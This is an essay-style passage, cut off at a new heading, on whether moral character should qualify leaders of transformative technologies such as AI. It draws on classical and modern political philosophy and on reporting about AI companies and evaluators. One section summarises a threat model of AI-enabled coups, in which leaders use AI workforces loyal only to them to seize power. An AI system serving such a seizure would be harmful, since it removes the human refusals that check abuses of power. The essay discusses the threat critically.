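# Character as a governance criterion for leaders of transformative technologies

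## What it means to make character a condition of leadership

Character as a governance criterion is the idea that a person's moral character should help decide whether they may hold power over a technology that could harm whole societies. Nuclear energy and artificial intelligence (AI) are the usual examples. Banking raises a similar problem, since a few reckless decisions at a large bank can ruin people who never dealt with it. In each of these fields, a small number of executives and officials make decisions that affect millions of others, and some of those decisions are irreversible. Most rules for these people limit what they may do, such as how much they may risk and whose signature they need. The practical question is whether the public should also care about their character.

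Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, said in a television interview that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making decisions about AI (Fortune, 2025). Asked who had elected him and Sam Altman, the head of rival OpenAI, he replied, "No one. Honestly, no one." A few months later, Angelo (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*, quoted him on the "certain randomness" of who ends up leading these firms, and on power concentrating "almost overnight, almost by accident". If he is right about the randomness, nobody has screened these leaders for character or anything else. The Week's *Who's who in the world of AI?* predicts that the personalities of chief executives will shape the course of AI as much as the technology does. A columnist in The Brussels Times sees public worry about trust spreading from AI systems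 to the people who own them.

### Character, virtue and institutional checks

A person's character is their set of lasting dispositions, such as honesty or cruelty, to notice, feel, choose and act in certain ways. Philosophers have traditionally thought of these traits as stable (they change slowly) and robust (they show across many kinds of situation). Someone who tells friends the truth but regularly lies to parents and teachers lacks the trait of honesty, to use an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Character*. A disposition can also exist without showing, so a person may be a coward for years before facing any danger. This makes it hard to judge the character of candidates for leadership, because they may first meet the relevant temptation in office.

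A virtue is a character trait that makes a person reliably act well for good reasons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003), someone who deals honestly only because it is to their advantage, or out of fear of discovery, is not an honest person. Two heads of AI laboratories might each report an alarming test result to a regulator, one because hiding it would be a deception and the other because a colleague would otherwise leak it. While the colleague is around, nobody can tell the two apart, and perhaps nobody needs to, but without the colleague only the first would report the result. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man who wants to molest children and holds back only because there is a police station across the street from the playground. He has done nothing punishable, but there is still something badly wrong with him.

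Virtue comes in degrees, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges that full virtue is rare. Most decent people have blind spots, and many do the right thing only after struggling against a contrary desire (called continence). A rule that reserved powerful posts for the fully virtuous would leave the posts empty, so a usable rule has to accept people who fall short of full virtue.

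A leader who means well also needs practical wisdom, Aristotle's *phronesis*, which is the ability to judge what a particular situation requires when no rule settles it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it by comparing a virtuous adult with a nice child, who has good intentions but often fails to carry them out because he doesn't know what helps people or which features of a situation matter most. Without this judgement, a good trait can even make things worse, as when courage enables a desperado to do far more harm than a timid man could. Similarly, boldness can make an executive with poor judgement more dangerous, even if he means no harm.

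An institutional check, such as a veto, an audit, a court or a vote, limits a leader whatever their character. A prior check can stop an act before it happens, whereas a lawsuit or a prison sentence comes afterwards. Whether an arrangement amounts to a prior check depends on its details. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a proposal that would require CAISI, a US government centre for testing AI, to evaluate new models before their release. The centre could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. In practice, the requirement's force would depend on whether the centre had enough staff and tools to keep up with every new model.

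### Where a character criterion can act

A character criterion is any rule or practice that makes gaining, keeping or using power depend on the holder's character. It can affect who is appointed to a post, who is removed from it, how much discretion the holder has, and who is chosen as successor.

The obvious way to make character a condition of leadership is to assess it before someone takes the job. Suppose a country requires a regulator's approval for the head of any company that enriches uranium. The best engineer in the field applies, but the regulator turns her down after finding that she spent years hiding faults from inspectors at her last plant.

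A character condition can also apply to removal. Suppose the director of a virus laboratory has broken no safety rule and meets every research target, but his board discovers that he has repeatedly lied to it about near-accidents. The laboratory's charter lets the board dismiss a director for dishonesty alone, and the board does so before anybody falls ill. It has better evidence than the uranium regulator had, because it has watched him use the power in question. But it acts later than the regulator did, when a leader may have allies and may already have done damage.

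A character criterion can set how much discretion a leader gets, without requiring a verdict that the leader is fit or unfit. Suppose two people hold the same title at AI laboratories owned by one company. The company lets one of them approve large training runs alone because she has long reported bad news to her superiors unasked. The other tends to keep bad news to himself, so he must take every run to a committee. Virtue comes in degrees, so a graded response suits it rather well, and the company can correct a misjudgement without firing anyone.

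Character can also be a condition of choosing the next leader. For example, a founder might own shares that carry the right to appoint the next chief executive. Under the company's articles, that right passes to an independent panel if an outside inquiry finds that he has punished employees for raising safety concerns. Such a condition is easy to neglect while the present leader is good, but a vain founder can undo whatever the other tests achieved by appointing a flatterer.

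### Competence, money, ideology and past conduct

Public argument about technology leaders tends to mix character with beliefs, skills and scientific judgement. *How to think about the AI gods* (VandeHei, 2026) condenses a book by the journalist Kevin Roose into portraits of three men. It portrays Amodei as thinking that he is building the equivalent of the atomic bomb and must get there before reckless people do, which is a belief about the world. It describes Altman as a gifted salesman, which is a skill, with a reputation among former colleagues for telling different people different things, which is a charge against his character. It presents Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as right early about using AI to predict the shapes of proteins and wrong about large language models, the technology behind chatbots, which is a matter of scientific judgement. This mixture may explain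 business strategy well, but it is not much help in deciding who should hold power.

Competence is the capacity to do the job, and an honest leader can still be very bad at it. The distinction between competence and character is slightly less clear for practical wisdom, because being wise includes knowing how to bring about real benefits. Still, someone can understand a reactor completely and fail to see that a frightened junior engineer deserves more attention than the schedule.

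Character concerns how a person responds to temptation, and financial interest is one source of temptation. In *AI Could Be Dangerous*, Kinzinger describes what several AI executives have at stake and asks who benefits when Altman predicts upheaval. He hints that the industry does, because such talk encourages investors to put their money in now. That is a fair question, but financial interest has its own remedies, such as making people disclose or sell their shares. Amodei and his six co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, according to Angelo, which reduces their financial interest but is weak evidence about their character. Amodei also insists that warning about risks is bad for business, whereas critics cited by The Week think his principles suit Anthropic's commercial interests. Even if one side won that argument, it would not settle whether he is sincere, because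 people often sincerely believe things that are profitable to them.

Confusing character with ideology can do real harm. Kinzinger does not trust the judgement of Elon Musk, who also owns an AI company, largely because of what Musk did with Twitter and his work for Donald Trump. Common Dreams' *Beware the Era of Egomaniacal AI Superheroes* combines the pay, private lives, opinions and management habits of several executives into a single charge of egomania. The executives make similar attacks on each other. Musk has called Anthropic misanthropic and evil, as Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Die Geister, die sie riefen* reports. Some of this bears on character, but honest people hold a wide range of political views, and whoever runs a test that counts the wrong politics as a vice can use it against opponents.

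Past conduct is the hardest to separate from character, because it is the main evidence anyone has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it "reckless" to attribute a virtue to someone based on one act, or even a series of similar acts, especially without knowing the person's reasons. One lie does not prove a dishonest character either, and someone with a spotless record may never have had the opportunity to do wrong. A court needs only to establish that an act took place in order to punish it, but a regulator who treats the same record as a sign of character is making a prediction, which can be wrong even when every fact in the record is true.

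### What is unusual about high-stakes technology

Any organisation would prefer honest leaders. The case for making character a formal criterion is stronger in transformative technologies because several features of these fields combine, each weakening the usual ways of correcting a bad leader.

There are few decision-makers, and AI may reduce the number of people whose cooperation they need. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, consider how leaders of AI projects, heads of state or military officials might use advanced systems to seize power. They worry that an AI workforce could be loyal only to an institution's leaders, and that a handful of people could have exclusive access to the most dangerous capabilities. Human employees can refuse an order or call a journalist. If they are replaced by AI systems that do neither, more depends on the scruples of whoever gives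 the orders. Amodei himself lists AI companies among the risks and says their governance "deserves a lot of scrutiny", in a passage quoted in Axios' *Anthropic's warning to the world* (2026).

Secrecy limits outside scrutiny. In the autumn of 2026 the nonprofit evaluator METR examined internal data at Anthropic to learn how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. Its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes the work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster, which would make the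 dangers worse. The safety part of his argument is reasonable and resembles the case for keeping weapon designs secret. It also means that some secrecy would remain even under leaders with nothing to hide.

The secrecy may well deepen. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who spoke about unreleased models far more powerful than the public ones. People at both companies were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety. Keeping a dangerous model inside the company might protect the public from misuse, but fewer outsiders would be able to notice what the company was doing with it.

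Rapid AI progress makes all of this harder. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports the evaluators' central estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The evaluators worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, and the models improved considerably in that time. They also reviewed a risk report that Anthropic had published in August. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), they agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Their review was made public in November. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the wise talking tree in *The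 Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello.

A slow correction is tolerable when the damage can be repaired. In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, Althaus and Baumann (2020) consider irreparable damage. They observe that dictators with strongly narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic traits had a part in some of the greatest catastrophes in history, and argue that such people could threaten humanity's long-term future if they had transformative AI. The historical claim is much firmer than the forecast. But if the forecast is even roughly right, the threat of punishment afterwards loses most of its use, because there may be no court left to impose it.

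Finally, the overseers know less than the people they oversee. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that outside evaluators see AI models at the company's discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement and one release at a time, and that expertise is increasingly concentrated in the private sector. Governments can still act. In June 2026, according to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Trump administration effectively restricted the deployment of Anthropic's most powerful class of models and asked OpenAI to hold one back temporarily, which the group describes as a de facto licensing scheme. An improvised check like that depends heavily on the judgement of the officials who impose it, so the question of character applies to them too.

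A leader's character matters more where checks are weak, but it is also harder to judge there. Secrecy hides the leader's conduct as well as the model, and an overseer who cannot evaluate a system will struggle to tell whether its owner is being candid about it.

### Three positions

Some people conclude that character should be required because rules and overseers fail where events are fastest and most secret, leaving only the leader's own reasons to guide decisions. Rules also need someone with the practical wisdom to apply them. Amodei has offered an insider's version of this view. By his account in The Decoder, he left OpenAI because he had lost trust in the sincerity of its leadership, not because of technical disagreement. He had led the project that built GPT-3, one of the company's early language models, yet people above him made the key decisions about governance, safety and release.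 The argument is that if a senior insider could do nothing about a leader he distrusted except leave, a leader's honesty should be assessed before the appointment.

Others would ignore character and put all the effort into institutions, because outsiders judge character poorly and a person may change. Even if outsiders could judge character reliably, everyone else would remain at the leader's mercy, however decent the leader was. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* reproduces an exchange in which Amodei says that a single government could abuse AI just as easily as a single company could, and suggests some kind of joint oversight by several elected governments. The article replies that a democratic process would start with whether to build the technology at all. It objects that Amodei has already made that decision for everyone else, a complaint that no improvement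 in his character would answer.

On the remaining view, character is a minimum condition that works only alongside institutions. Leaders need not be admirable, but they must meet a basic standard, perhaps no higher than not habitually deceiving the people who oversee them, with checks providing the remaining protection. One argument for this view is that many checks depend on the conduct of the people under them. The outside assessment of Anthropic, for example, took place because the company invited it, and so much of the evidence is redacted that the public has to rely on the evaluators' judgement more than is ideal, as Infobae notes. Critics object that a character test looks redundant if the checks work, and that such a low standard will not protect anyone if the checks fail. Defenders have to show that the test would catch people whom the checks miss, and that overseers who trust the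 test would not start checking less.

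## The case for requiring virtue

The idea that power should go to good people is much older than nuclear energy or AI. Plato, Aristotle and Confucius argued for it for different reasons, some of which apply to a modern laboratory better than others.

### Knowledge of what is good

Plato, in *The Republic*, treats ruling as a skill that most people who want to rule have never learned. He compares the city to a ship. The captain is taller and stronger than anyone else aboard, but he is a little deaf, sees poorly and knows little about navigation. The sailors fight over the helm, although none of them has studied steering, and they are ready to cut to pieces anyone who says that steering can be taught. They drug the captain, take the ship and praise whoever helped them as an able seaman. Only one man is fit to steer, because he has studied the seasons, the stars and the winds, but the sailors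 call him a useless star-gazer.

According to Plato, a ruler needs to know the good. Other knowledge is worth having only if one knows what it is good for, so someone who cannot see why justice is good will guard it poorly. This counts against treating technical brilliance as a qualification to govern. An engineer may know better than anyone how to make an AI model more capable without knowing whether that would benefit anybody. Plato tied the good to his theory of Forms, perfect and unchanging objects that only philosophers come to know. But as McAleer points out in *The Philosopher's Virtues*, one can reject the Forms and still agree that ideal rulers would know what is best for the city.

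Plato also thinks that people who love knowledge will be virtuous. He argues that desire is like a stream, and if most of it runs towards learning, little is left for money and bodily pleasure. This is hard to believe, since plenty of people have loved both mathematics and money. He is more convincing when he argues that the most gifted natures become the worst if they are badly educated, whereas weak natures never do much good or harm. He also thinks that quick minds tend to be unsteady and steady ones tend to fall asleep over hard study, so he wants to test future rulers in dangers and pleasures as well as in their studies. If he is right, hiring for talent alone is riskier the more talented the people are.

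The comparison with the ship is incomplete, because passengers usually agree on the port and can tell whether they have reached it, but citizens disagree about where to go. Plato acknowledges this disagreement, reporting that most people think the good is pleasure, while cleverer people think it is knowledge. When his friends press him for his own answer, Socrates, the main speaker, declines to define the good and compares it to the sun. Nobody could examine candidates for office in a subject so disputed and undefined. A more modest requirement is still reasonable, that leaders should care what their technology is good for and be able to discuss it with people who doubt that it is good for anything.

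### When no candidate has everything

Aristotle, in *Politics*, lists three qualifications for the highest offices: loyalty to the established constitution, great administrative ability, and virtue of the kind proper to that form of government. He then asks why virtue is needed, since an able and loyal person would presumably act in the public interest anyway. He answers that such a person may still lack self-control. People neglect their own interests even though they know and love them, so they may neglect the public's interests in the same way. The head of a laboratory, for example, might sincerely want a safe product and know exactly which tests are missing, yet launch early because he cannot bear to see a rival go first. More loyalty or expertise would not make up for his lack of self-control.

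Often nobody has all three qualifications. Aristotle advises considering which qualities the post needs and how rare they are. In choosing a general, a city should weigh skill more than virtue, because few people have military skill and many have virtue. The opposite holds for a treasurer, who needs more virtue than most people have but only ordinary knowledge.

A technology leader's job resembles both the general's and the treasurer's. Building an advanced AI model takes rare ability, as commanding an army does. But a company can hire scientists, and its chief executive mostly decides what to do with their work and looks after things in which others have a stake, such as users' data and evidence about risks, which is closer to a treasurer's job. Where a company can split the posts, Aristotle's rule suggests weighing experience more for whoever directs the research, and honesty more for whoever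 guards the models and reports the test results. The rule gives no clear answer when one person does everything. This may change as AI takes over more of the research, because technical skill should become less scarce and the chief executive's job more like the treasurer's.

The advice about generals also dates from a time when cities could remove them. The Athenians, for example, elected theirs for a year at a time. Accepting a bad man for his skill is riskier when nobody can dismiss him.

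Of the three qualifications, loyalty to the constitution has the least obvious meaning in a company. Aristotle means loyalty to the city's constitution, though people in a company might take it to mean devotion to the founder's mission. He distinguishes between doing what democrats or oligarchs enjoy and doing what allows a democracy or an oligarchy to last. By that standard, a loyal executive in a democracy accepts limits that preserve the democracy, even if the company could achieve more without them.

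### Ruling by example

Confucius was interested in how a ruler's virtue affects everyone else. In Eno's translation, *The Analects of Confucius* (2015), Confucius compares a virtuous ruler to the North Star, which stays in its place while the other stars pay reverence to it. He warns that people ruled by policies and punishments will evade them and feel no shame, whereas people ruled by virtue and *li*, the ceremonial forms of civilised life, will develop a sense of shame and fulfil their roles.

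Confucius was bluntest with Ji Kangzi, the head of a clan that had taken much of the real power in the state of Lu from its duke. When Ji asked what to do about bandits, Confucius said that if Ji were not covetous himself, people would not steal even if he rewarded them for it. When Ji suggested killing people who had strayed from the right way, Confucius saw no use in it. He compared the virtue of the *junzi* to wind and that of ordinary people to grass, which bends before it.

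The remark about bandits is surely false if taken literally, but a narrower version is plausible inside an organisation, where people watch the boss to learn what matters. If a chief executive hides an awkward test result, the staff will learn more from that than from the code of conduct. Eno notes that *junzi* may refer here to a moral exemplar or to a man in power. If it means anyone in power, bad examples spread as well as good ones, which makes the leader's character even more important.

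The philosopher Daniel A. Bell has developed this tradition into a modern theory of political meritocracy, a system that aims to select and promote leaders of superior ability and virtue. In *Introduction to The China Model* (2018), first published in his 2015 book, Bell objects that elections favour voters over others affected by a policy, such as foreigners and future generations. This objection clearly applies to technologies whose harms cross borders and may last for centuries. He defends an improved version of the Chinese system, with democracy at the bottom, experiments in the middle and meritocracy at the top. According to the review *The China Model* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he would identify virtuous officials mainly through peer evaluation, with some help from examinations on classic texts that celebrate the virtues.

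In a reply to commentators, Bell (2017) conceded that China's political system had clearly not done a good job of promoting virtuous officials, because virtue requires at a minimum that officials not misuse public resources for private ends. His remedies for corruption include independent supervisory bodies, higher salaries and better moral education. The political scientist Andrew Nathan, writing in ChinaFile's *The Problem With the China Model*, thinks Bell has misunderstood the cause. He argues that officials abuse power because nothing independent restrains them, regardless of how they got their posts. Nathan also sees no reason to believe that the winners of a contest of political ambition are morally better than ordinary citizens.

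Other critics object to the theory itself. Huang Yushun, replying to Bell in the same journal, calls it a denial of popular sovereignty and a road to totalitarianism. Sungmoon Kim explores a version of meritocracy that drops the simple assumption that leaders' superior virtue causes good public outcomes. The Confucian tradition does not settle the matter, since Zhang and Bell both argue from it in *Which Political System Is Appropriate for China*, Zhang for elections and Bell for selection by ability and virtue.

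Nathan's objection is very strong against anyone who wants virtuous leaders instead of checks, but much weaker against a character criterion that works alongside checks, which is roughly what the American founders had in mind. Madison is better known for setting ambition against ambition in *Federalist 51*, but in *Federalist 57* (1788), which Alexander Hamilton also claimed to have written, he held that every constitution should first seek rulers with "most wisdom to discern, and most virtue to pursue" the common good. It should then take precautions to keep them virtuous. Madison left voters to judge merit and welcomed the absence of any qualification of wealth, birth, religion or profession. He expected representatives to feel gratitude and pride, but thought these feelings "very insufficient" without frequent elections. He was also reassured that representatives would have to live under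 their own laws.

Few technology leaders face elections. They share some of the risks they create, since a nuclear accident or an AI catastrophe could harm them like anyone else. But a leader who used AI to seize power might escape the consequences entirely. If Madison was right that good intentions fade without regular reminders, choosing a good leader once is not enough.

### Power over a future nobody can foresee

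The older arguments for requiring virtue concern rulers in general. The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas argued in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) that modern technology had changed what ethics needs to cover. Earlier moralists could assume that an act's important effects fell on people nearby and fairly soon, so a decent person with ordinary knowledge could judge it. Technology can now affect people not yet born and permanently damage the conditions of human life.

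Jonas argued that responsibility grows with power. Parents are responsible for a newborn because its life depends on them, whether or not it ever repays them. Future people depend on the present generation in a similar way, and they cannot bargain, vote or sue. Jonas thought that people's power to act was growing faster than their ability to predict the results. He therefore wanted decision-makers to give gloomy forecasts more weight than hopeful ones, and never to gamble with the existence of humanity.

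Since the future victims cannot enforce these duties, a lot depends on whether powerful people feel bound by them, which is a good reason to care about character. But if a technology gives someone more responsibility than any person can bear, society could take away some of their power rather than look for a better person to hold it. That search can lead to worrying conclusions. Jonas himself was willing to consider whether an autocracy might protect the future better than a democracy.

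Shannon Vallor argues in *Technology and the Virtues* (2016) that nobody can tell which technologies will exist in a few decades or how people will live with them, a condition she calls acute technosocial opacity. People therefore cannot write all the right rules in advance or add up the consequences of each choice. She proposes cultivating traits that would help in many possible futures, such as honesty, humility and courage, together with the practical wisdom to apply them. Parents do something similar when they raise a child without knowing what the child will face.

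Vallor writes about the moral education of whole societies and does not propose screening chief executives. Still, if unforeseeable change makes character important for the people who use a technology, it should matter at least as much for those who decide to release it. The main doubt is whether old virtues transfer to new situations. Someone who learned honesty in ordinary business may not know what it requires when publishing a safety finding would also help attackers. Practical wisdom is supposed to let people answer such questions, but it is probably rarer than honesty.

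### The argument from incomplete rules

Even in Plato's ideal city, good laws would not be enough. The city would always need some living authority who understood the constitution as its lawgiver had. This thought can be developed into a general argument that does not depend on Plato's view of the good or on Confucius's faith in example:

1. Rules for people in power never settle every decision.
2. A new technology leaves more decisions unsettled, because rule-makers cannot foresee what it will do.
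3. The person in power settles those decisions at their own discretion.
4. That person's character governs how they use their discretion.

So anyone who grants power over a new technology has reason to consider the character of the person receiving it.

It is hard to deny that rules are incomplete. Strict rules can greatly reduce discretion, but they cannot remove it. Even if a regulator forbade everything the rules do not expressly allow, someone would still have to decide whether a new procedure counts as a permitted one, and in an emergency, doing nothing can be the most dangerous choice.

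New technology usually leaves more gaps in the rules, because rule-makers have few past cases to learn from. Anthropic had a written early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, but deciding whether its July 2026 models had crossed it still took judgement. Experience fills many of these gaps, however, as it has in aviation, and a company that lobbies against regulation creates some of its own discretion. In such cases it may be better to write the missing rule than to search for someone who can be trusted without it. The argument for requiring virtue is most persuasive where a technology changes faster than people can learn from it, as AI does now.

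The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that discretion belongs to the leader. Somebody has to decide the unsettled cases, but it could be a board, a regulator or a court. On a panel of five, the others can outvote one dishonest member. The argument therefore cannot show that good leaders are better than good institutions. However, a panel can decide only the cases that reach it, and the leader often controls which ones do. For example, a chief executive who learns of an alarming result has to decide whether to tell the board. Panel members also have discretion, so their character matters too.

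The argument for requiring virtue needs only the claim that character makes some difference to how leaders use their discretion. Knowledge, incentives and colleagues also play a part, and situationists hold that circumstances explain conduct better than character traits do. Suppose that a leader has twenty opportunities to hide bad news. If she would hide it one time in a hundred, the chance that she ever does so is about 18 percent. If she would hide it one time in ten, the chance is about 88 percent. These numbers are invented, and real temptations are not independent of each other, but the example illustrates how two leaders who would behave identically on most single occasions could differ greatly over a career.

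I think most people would agree that, with that change, the argument is a sound reason to pay attention to character. Making character a formal condition needs more justification, because a test can be unfair or harmful even if the quality it is meant to measure is important.

### Whose idea of virtue?

People disagree about what virtue is. Some admire boldness in the head of an AI company, while others would call the same trait recklessness. Tiwald and Reid (2024), in *Meritocracy and the Tests of Virtue in Greek and Confucian Political Thought*, acknowledge the problem but agree with the political philosopher Joseph Chan that people from different cultures can largely agree on some of the virtues they expect of officials. They observe that audiences can judge the heroes and villains in films set in other cultures. That is true, but film-makers usually make those judgments easy. The debate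 over China offers better evidence, since Bell and Nathan disagree about how to choose rulers but both regard corruption as a failure.

A character criterion can avoid much of the disagreement by being narrow. It could exclude people who habitually deceive their overseers or use their position for private gain, and ignore candidates' ambition, manners and views on how fast to build AI. People would still disagree about how to apply it. Two people who both demand honesty may differ over whether Anthropic's redactions in METR's assessment were sensible caution or concealment. Someone has to rule on such cases, and whoever does gains power over the leaders.

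The more serious objection is that a test of virtue favours the people who write it. Tiwald and Reid describe how Chinese governments from the late Han dynasty to the early Sui, roughly the second century to the sixth, chose high officials largely on local recommendations, often explicitly for their good character. A small set of powerful families held most of the offices for generations, though one would expect good character to be fairly widespread. Tiwald and Reid find a related worry in Aristotle's discussion of Carthage. The Carthaginians had a reason to consider wealth when choosing rulers, since rulers need leisure and leisure takes money, but they ended up selling the highest offices.

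The Legalists, rivals of the Confucians, concluded that virtue had no objective criteria and that rulers should promote officials for countable achievements, such as enemies killed in battle. This makes favouritism harder, but only by abandoning virtue as a criterion, since killing many enemies is poor evidence that someone will be honest with the treasury.

Whoever writes a test of virtue for AI leaders could write it to favor themselves. The leading companies might well define virtue as devotion to missions like their own, and a government could write a test that excludes its critics. Aristotle warned that people who find all virtue in their own party's principles push matters to extremes, and his warning applies to both company founders and government ministers.

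It would help if the test barred people for proven misconduct instead of ranking them by excellence, and if its designers published the grounds in advance, kept competitors off the panel and allowed an appeal to a court. These safeguards are all institutional, so even a committed believer in virtue has to rely on institutions. A test that can only disqualify is also less open to abuse. Its designers would find it much harder to install a friend, although they could still do harm by excluding an enemy.

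## Which traits count, and whether a good leader must be a good person

A test that excludes people for bad character needs a list of the traits that count. A long line of political thinkers has held that a good person may make a bad ruler. If they are right, choosing the obvious traits, those of ordinary moral goodness, would exclude some of the best candidates.

### Learning to do wrong

Machiavelli argued in *The Prince*, written between 1513 and 1516, that anyone who always tries to act well will be ruined, because so many other people do not. A prince who wants to keep his state must therefore know how to do wrong, and do it when necessary. Machiavelli thought this could even be better for the prince's subjects. A generous prince runs out of money and has to tax people heavily, so a miserly one is kinder to nearly everybody. Cesare Borgia's cruelty brought peace to the Romagna, whereas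 the Florentines allowed Pistoia to be destroyed because they did not want to seem cruel. A prince should also break his word when keeping it would hurt him, since other people would break theirs.

Machiavelli told princes to stick to the good when they could. He also told them to seem merciful, faithful and honest however they acted, because few people get close enough to a prince to learn what he is really like. This is a problem for any character criterion, since the candidates who look most virtuous may be the best at pretending.

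Machiavelli's argument depends heavily on the prince's situation. The prince has no court to enforce other people's promises, and nobody can safely challenge him. A chief executive usually has contracts, courts and a board. The Roman general Scipio was so lenient that his army rebelled in Spain, and he failed to punish an officer who had ravaged the Locrians. Machiavelli says this leniency would eventually have destroyed Scipio's reputation if he had commanded alone, but because he served under the Senate, it stayed hidden and even added to his glory. A leader's faults are easier to tolerate when somebody else can correct them. Lying to the Senate would have been a different kind of fault, because it would have prevented the senators from correcting anything.

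### Conviction and responsibility

In *Politics as a Vocation* (1919), the German sociologist Max Weber asked what kind of person should be allowed to put a hand on "the wheel of history". He wanted someone with passion for a cause, a feeling of responsibility, and a sense of proportion, meaning the ability to face reality calmly and from a distance. He thought the politician's daily enemy was vanity, which tempts people to care more about the impression they make than about the outcome.

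Weber distinguished an ethic of conviction (also translated as an "ethic of ultimate ends") from an ethic of responsibility. Someone who follows the ethic of conviction does what is right and leaves the results to God. If you prove to a revolutionary trade unionist who holds this ethic that his action will worsen the oppression of his own class, he will be unmoved. If things go badly, he blames the world or other people's stupidity. Someone who follows the ethic of responsibility answers for the foreseeable results of his actions, including those caused by other people's foolishness or selfishness. Good ends sometimes require dubious means, and Weber thought no ethical theory could settle when the ends justify them. He advised people who wanted to save their souls to stay out of politics.

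The contrast is too sharp. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands* points out that people can accept absolute prohibitions and still care about consequences, or reject them and care about more than consequences. But the distinction does identify a real difference in whether leaders treat a bad result as their responsibility.

### The leader who orders torture

The problem of dirty hands is that a leader may have to do something morally wrong to fulfill the duties of office. The American political theorist Michael Walzer (1973), in *Political Action*, imagines a politician who wins office by promising to end a colonial war. He travels to the colony's capital to negotiate, where a terrorist campaign is under way. The authorities have captured a rebel leader who probably knows the location of several bombs hidden in apartment buildings and set to go off within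 24 hours. The politician believes that torture is always wrong, and said so angrily when he ran for office, but he orders the man's torture to save the people in the buildings.

Walzer holds that the politician was right to give the order but is guilty of a moral crime, so he should feel guilt and not only sadness. A soldier who thinks killing in a just war is sad but permissible has nothing to confess, whereas the politician has broken a rule he still accepts. Walzer distinguishes feeling guilty from being guilty with the example of a firing squad in which some of the rifles hold blanks and nobody knows which. If the execution is justified, the blanks spare innocent men a painful feeling. But if a member of the squad believes the prisoner is innocent and takes part for some overriding reason, he can't take comfort in the chance of a blank unless he never took his belief seriously. Walzer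 thinks the politician can show he is good enough for politics, but not too good for it, only by being willing to bear his guilt.

The philosopher Kai Nielsen thinks this is confused. He holds that the politician should choose the lesser evil, and that a politician who does so may feel guilty without being guilty. Walzer had already considered a similar idea, that guilty feelings are useful because they make people slower to break good rules. He replied that the more fully someone accepted this explanation, the less guilt they would feel, so the benefit would disappear. That is a good point about psychology, but it does not show that the politician is guilty.

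Absolutists reply that the leader should not have ordered the torture at all. Henry Shue, who once allowed that torture might be permissible in extreme cases, came to regard ticking-bomb stories as "dreamland", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A real interrogator can rarely be sure that he has the right prisoner and enough time. In 1973 Walzer's examples of dirty hands included a candidate who wins an election by promising school-building contracts to a dishonest local party boss, but he later restricted the term to cases in which a community's survival is at stake.

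Even if Walzer is right about guilt, it would be a poor test for choosing leaders, because a hypocrite can fake it. He saw this weakness in Weber's tragic hero, who lies and sends men to their deaths with a heavy heart, and who alone decides how much he should suffer for it. Walzer preferred punishment by others, like the punishment a civil disobedient accepts for breaking the law, but admitted that hardly anyone can impose it on a politician.

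### Lying to the board

Suppose the chief executive of an AI company learns that its new model can find ways to disable power grids. Her board wants to license the model to a rival that she considers reckless. She could falsely tell the directors that the model failed its tests and is not worth selling. Suppose also that her concern about the rival is sincere and correct.

Machiavelli would tell her to lie if honest means would not work, and to keep up her reputation for honesty. A follower of Weber's ethic of conviction might refuse to lie whatever the rival did, or might lie regardless of the consequences if she was convinced that the model must never spread. Weber's ethic of responsibility would require her to weigh all the foreseeable results, including later decisions that the board makes on false information, but he gives no formula for weighing them. Nielsen would tell her to lie if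 that was the lesser evil, and would see nothing to atone for. Walzer's original standard allows her to lie if enough is at stake, but she still wrongs the board and should atone for it. His later standard allows her to lie only if the rival threatens a whole community's survival.

The political theorist Dennis Thompson (2010) argues in *Constitutional Character* that officials may deceive if the goal is widely acceptable, there is no reasonable alternative (such as declining to comment), the deception is an isolated incident, and others can review it later. After the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy denied having discussed anything but Cuba with the Soviets, although he had privately promised to remove American missiles from Turkey. Thompson thinks this denial may have met every condition except later review, because the public learned the truth only after many years.

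The chief executive has a weaker case for lying than Kennedy had. Most people would share her goal, but she has not yet tried telling the board the truth, threatening to resign or going to a regulator. The rival will remain, so she would have to keep up the lie indefinitely. She would also be deceiving the people whose job is to review her conduct.

A general licence to deceive would defeat oversight. A board depends largely on what the chief executive tells it. If she may lie whenever she thinks the stakes are high enough, the directors have less reason to trust her on the decisions that matter most. Limiting the licence to leaders with good judgement would not help, because the board would have to check that judgement against the facts she was hiding. Many leaders could also claim the licence at once. Amodei left OpenAI because he distrusted its leadership, and Musk has called Anthropic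 evil, so it is easy to imagine several heads of AI companies each concluding that a worse rival justified a lie.

The rules should not permit a leader to lie to her board, even if the board were so corrupt, and the danger so great, that lying would be right. In that case she could lie, confess as soon as the danger had passed, and accept dismissal. A leader who expects to lose her job for lying will probably do it less often than one who has permission. An open refusal would also do less damage than a lie. If she says that she will not hand over the model and will not explain why, the directors at least know that she is withholding something.

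### Character that serves the institution

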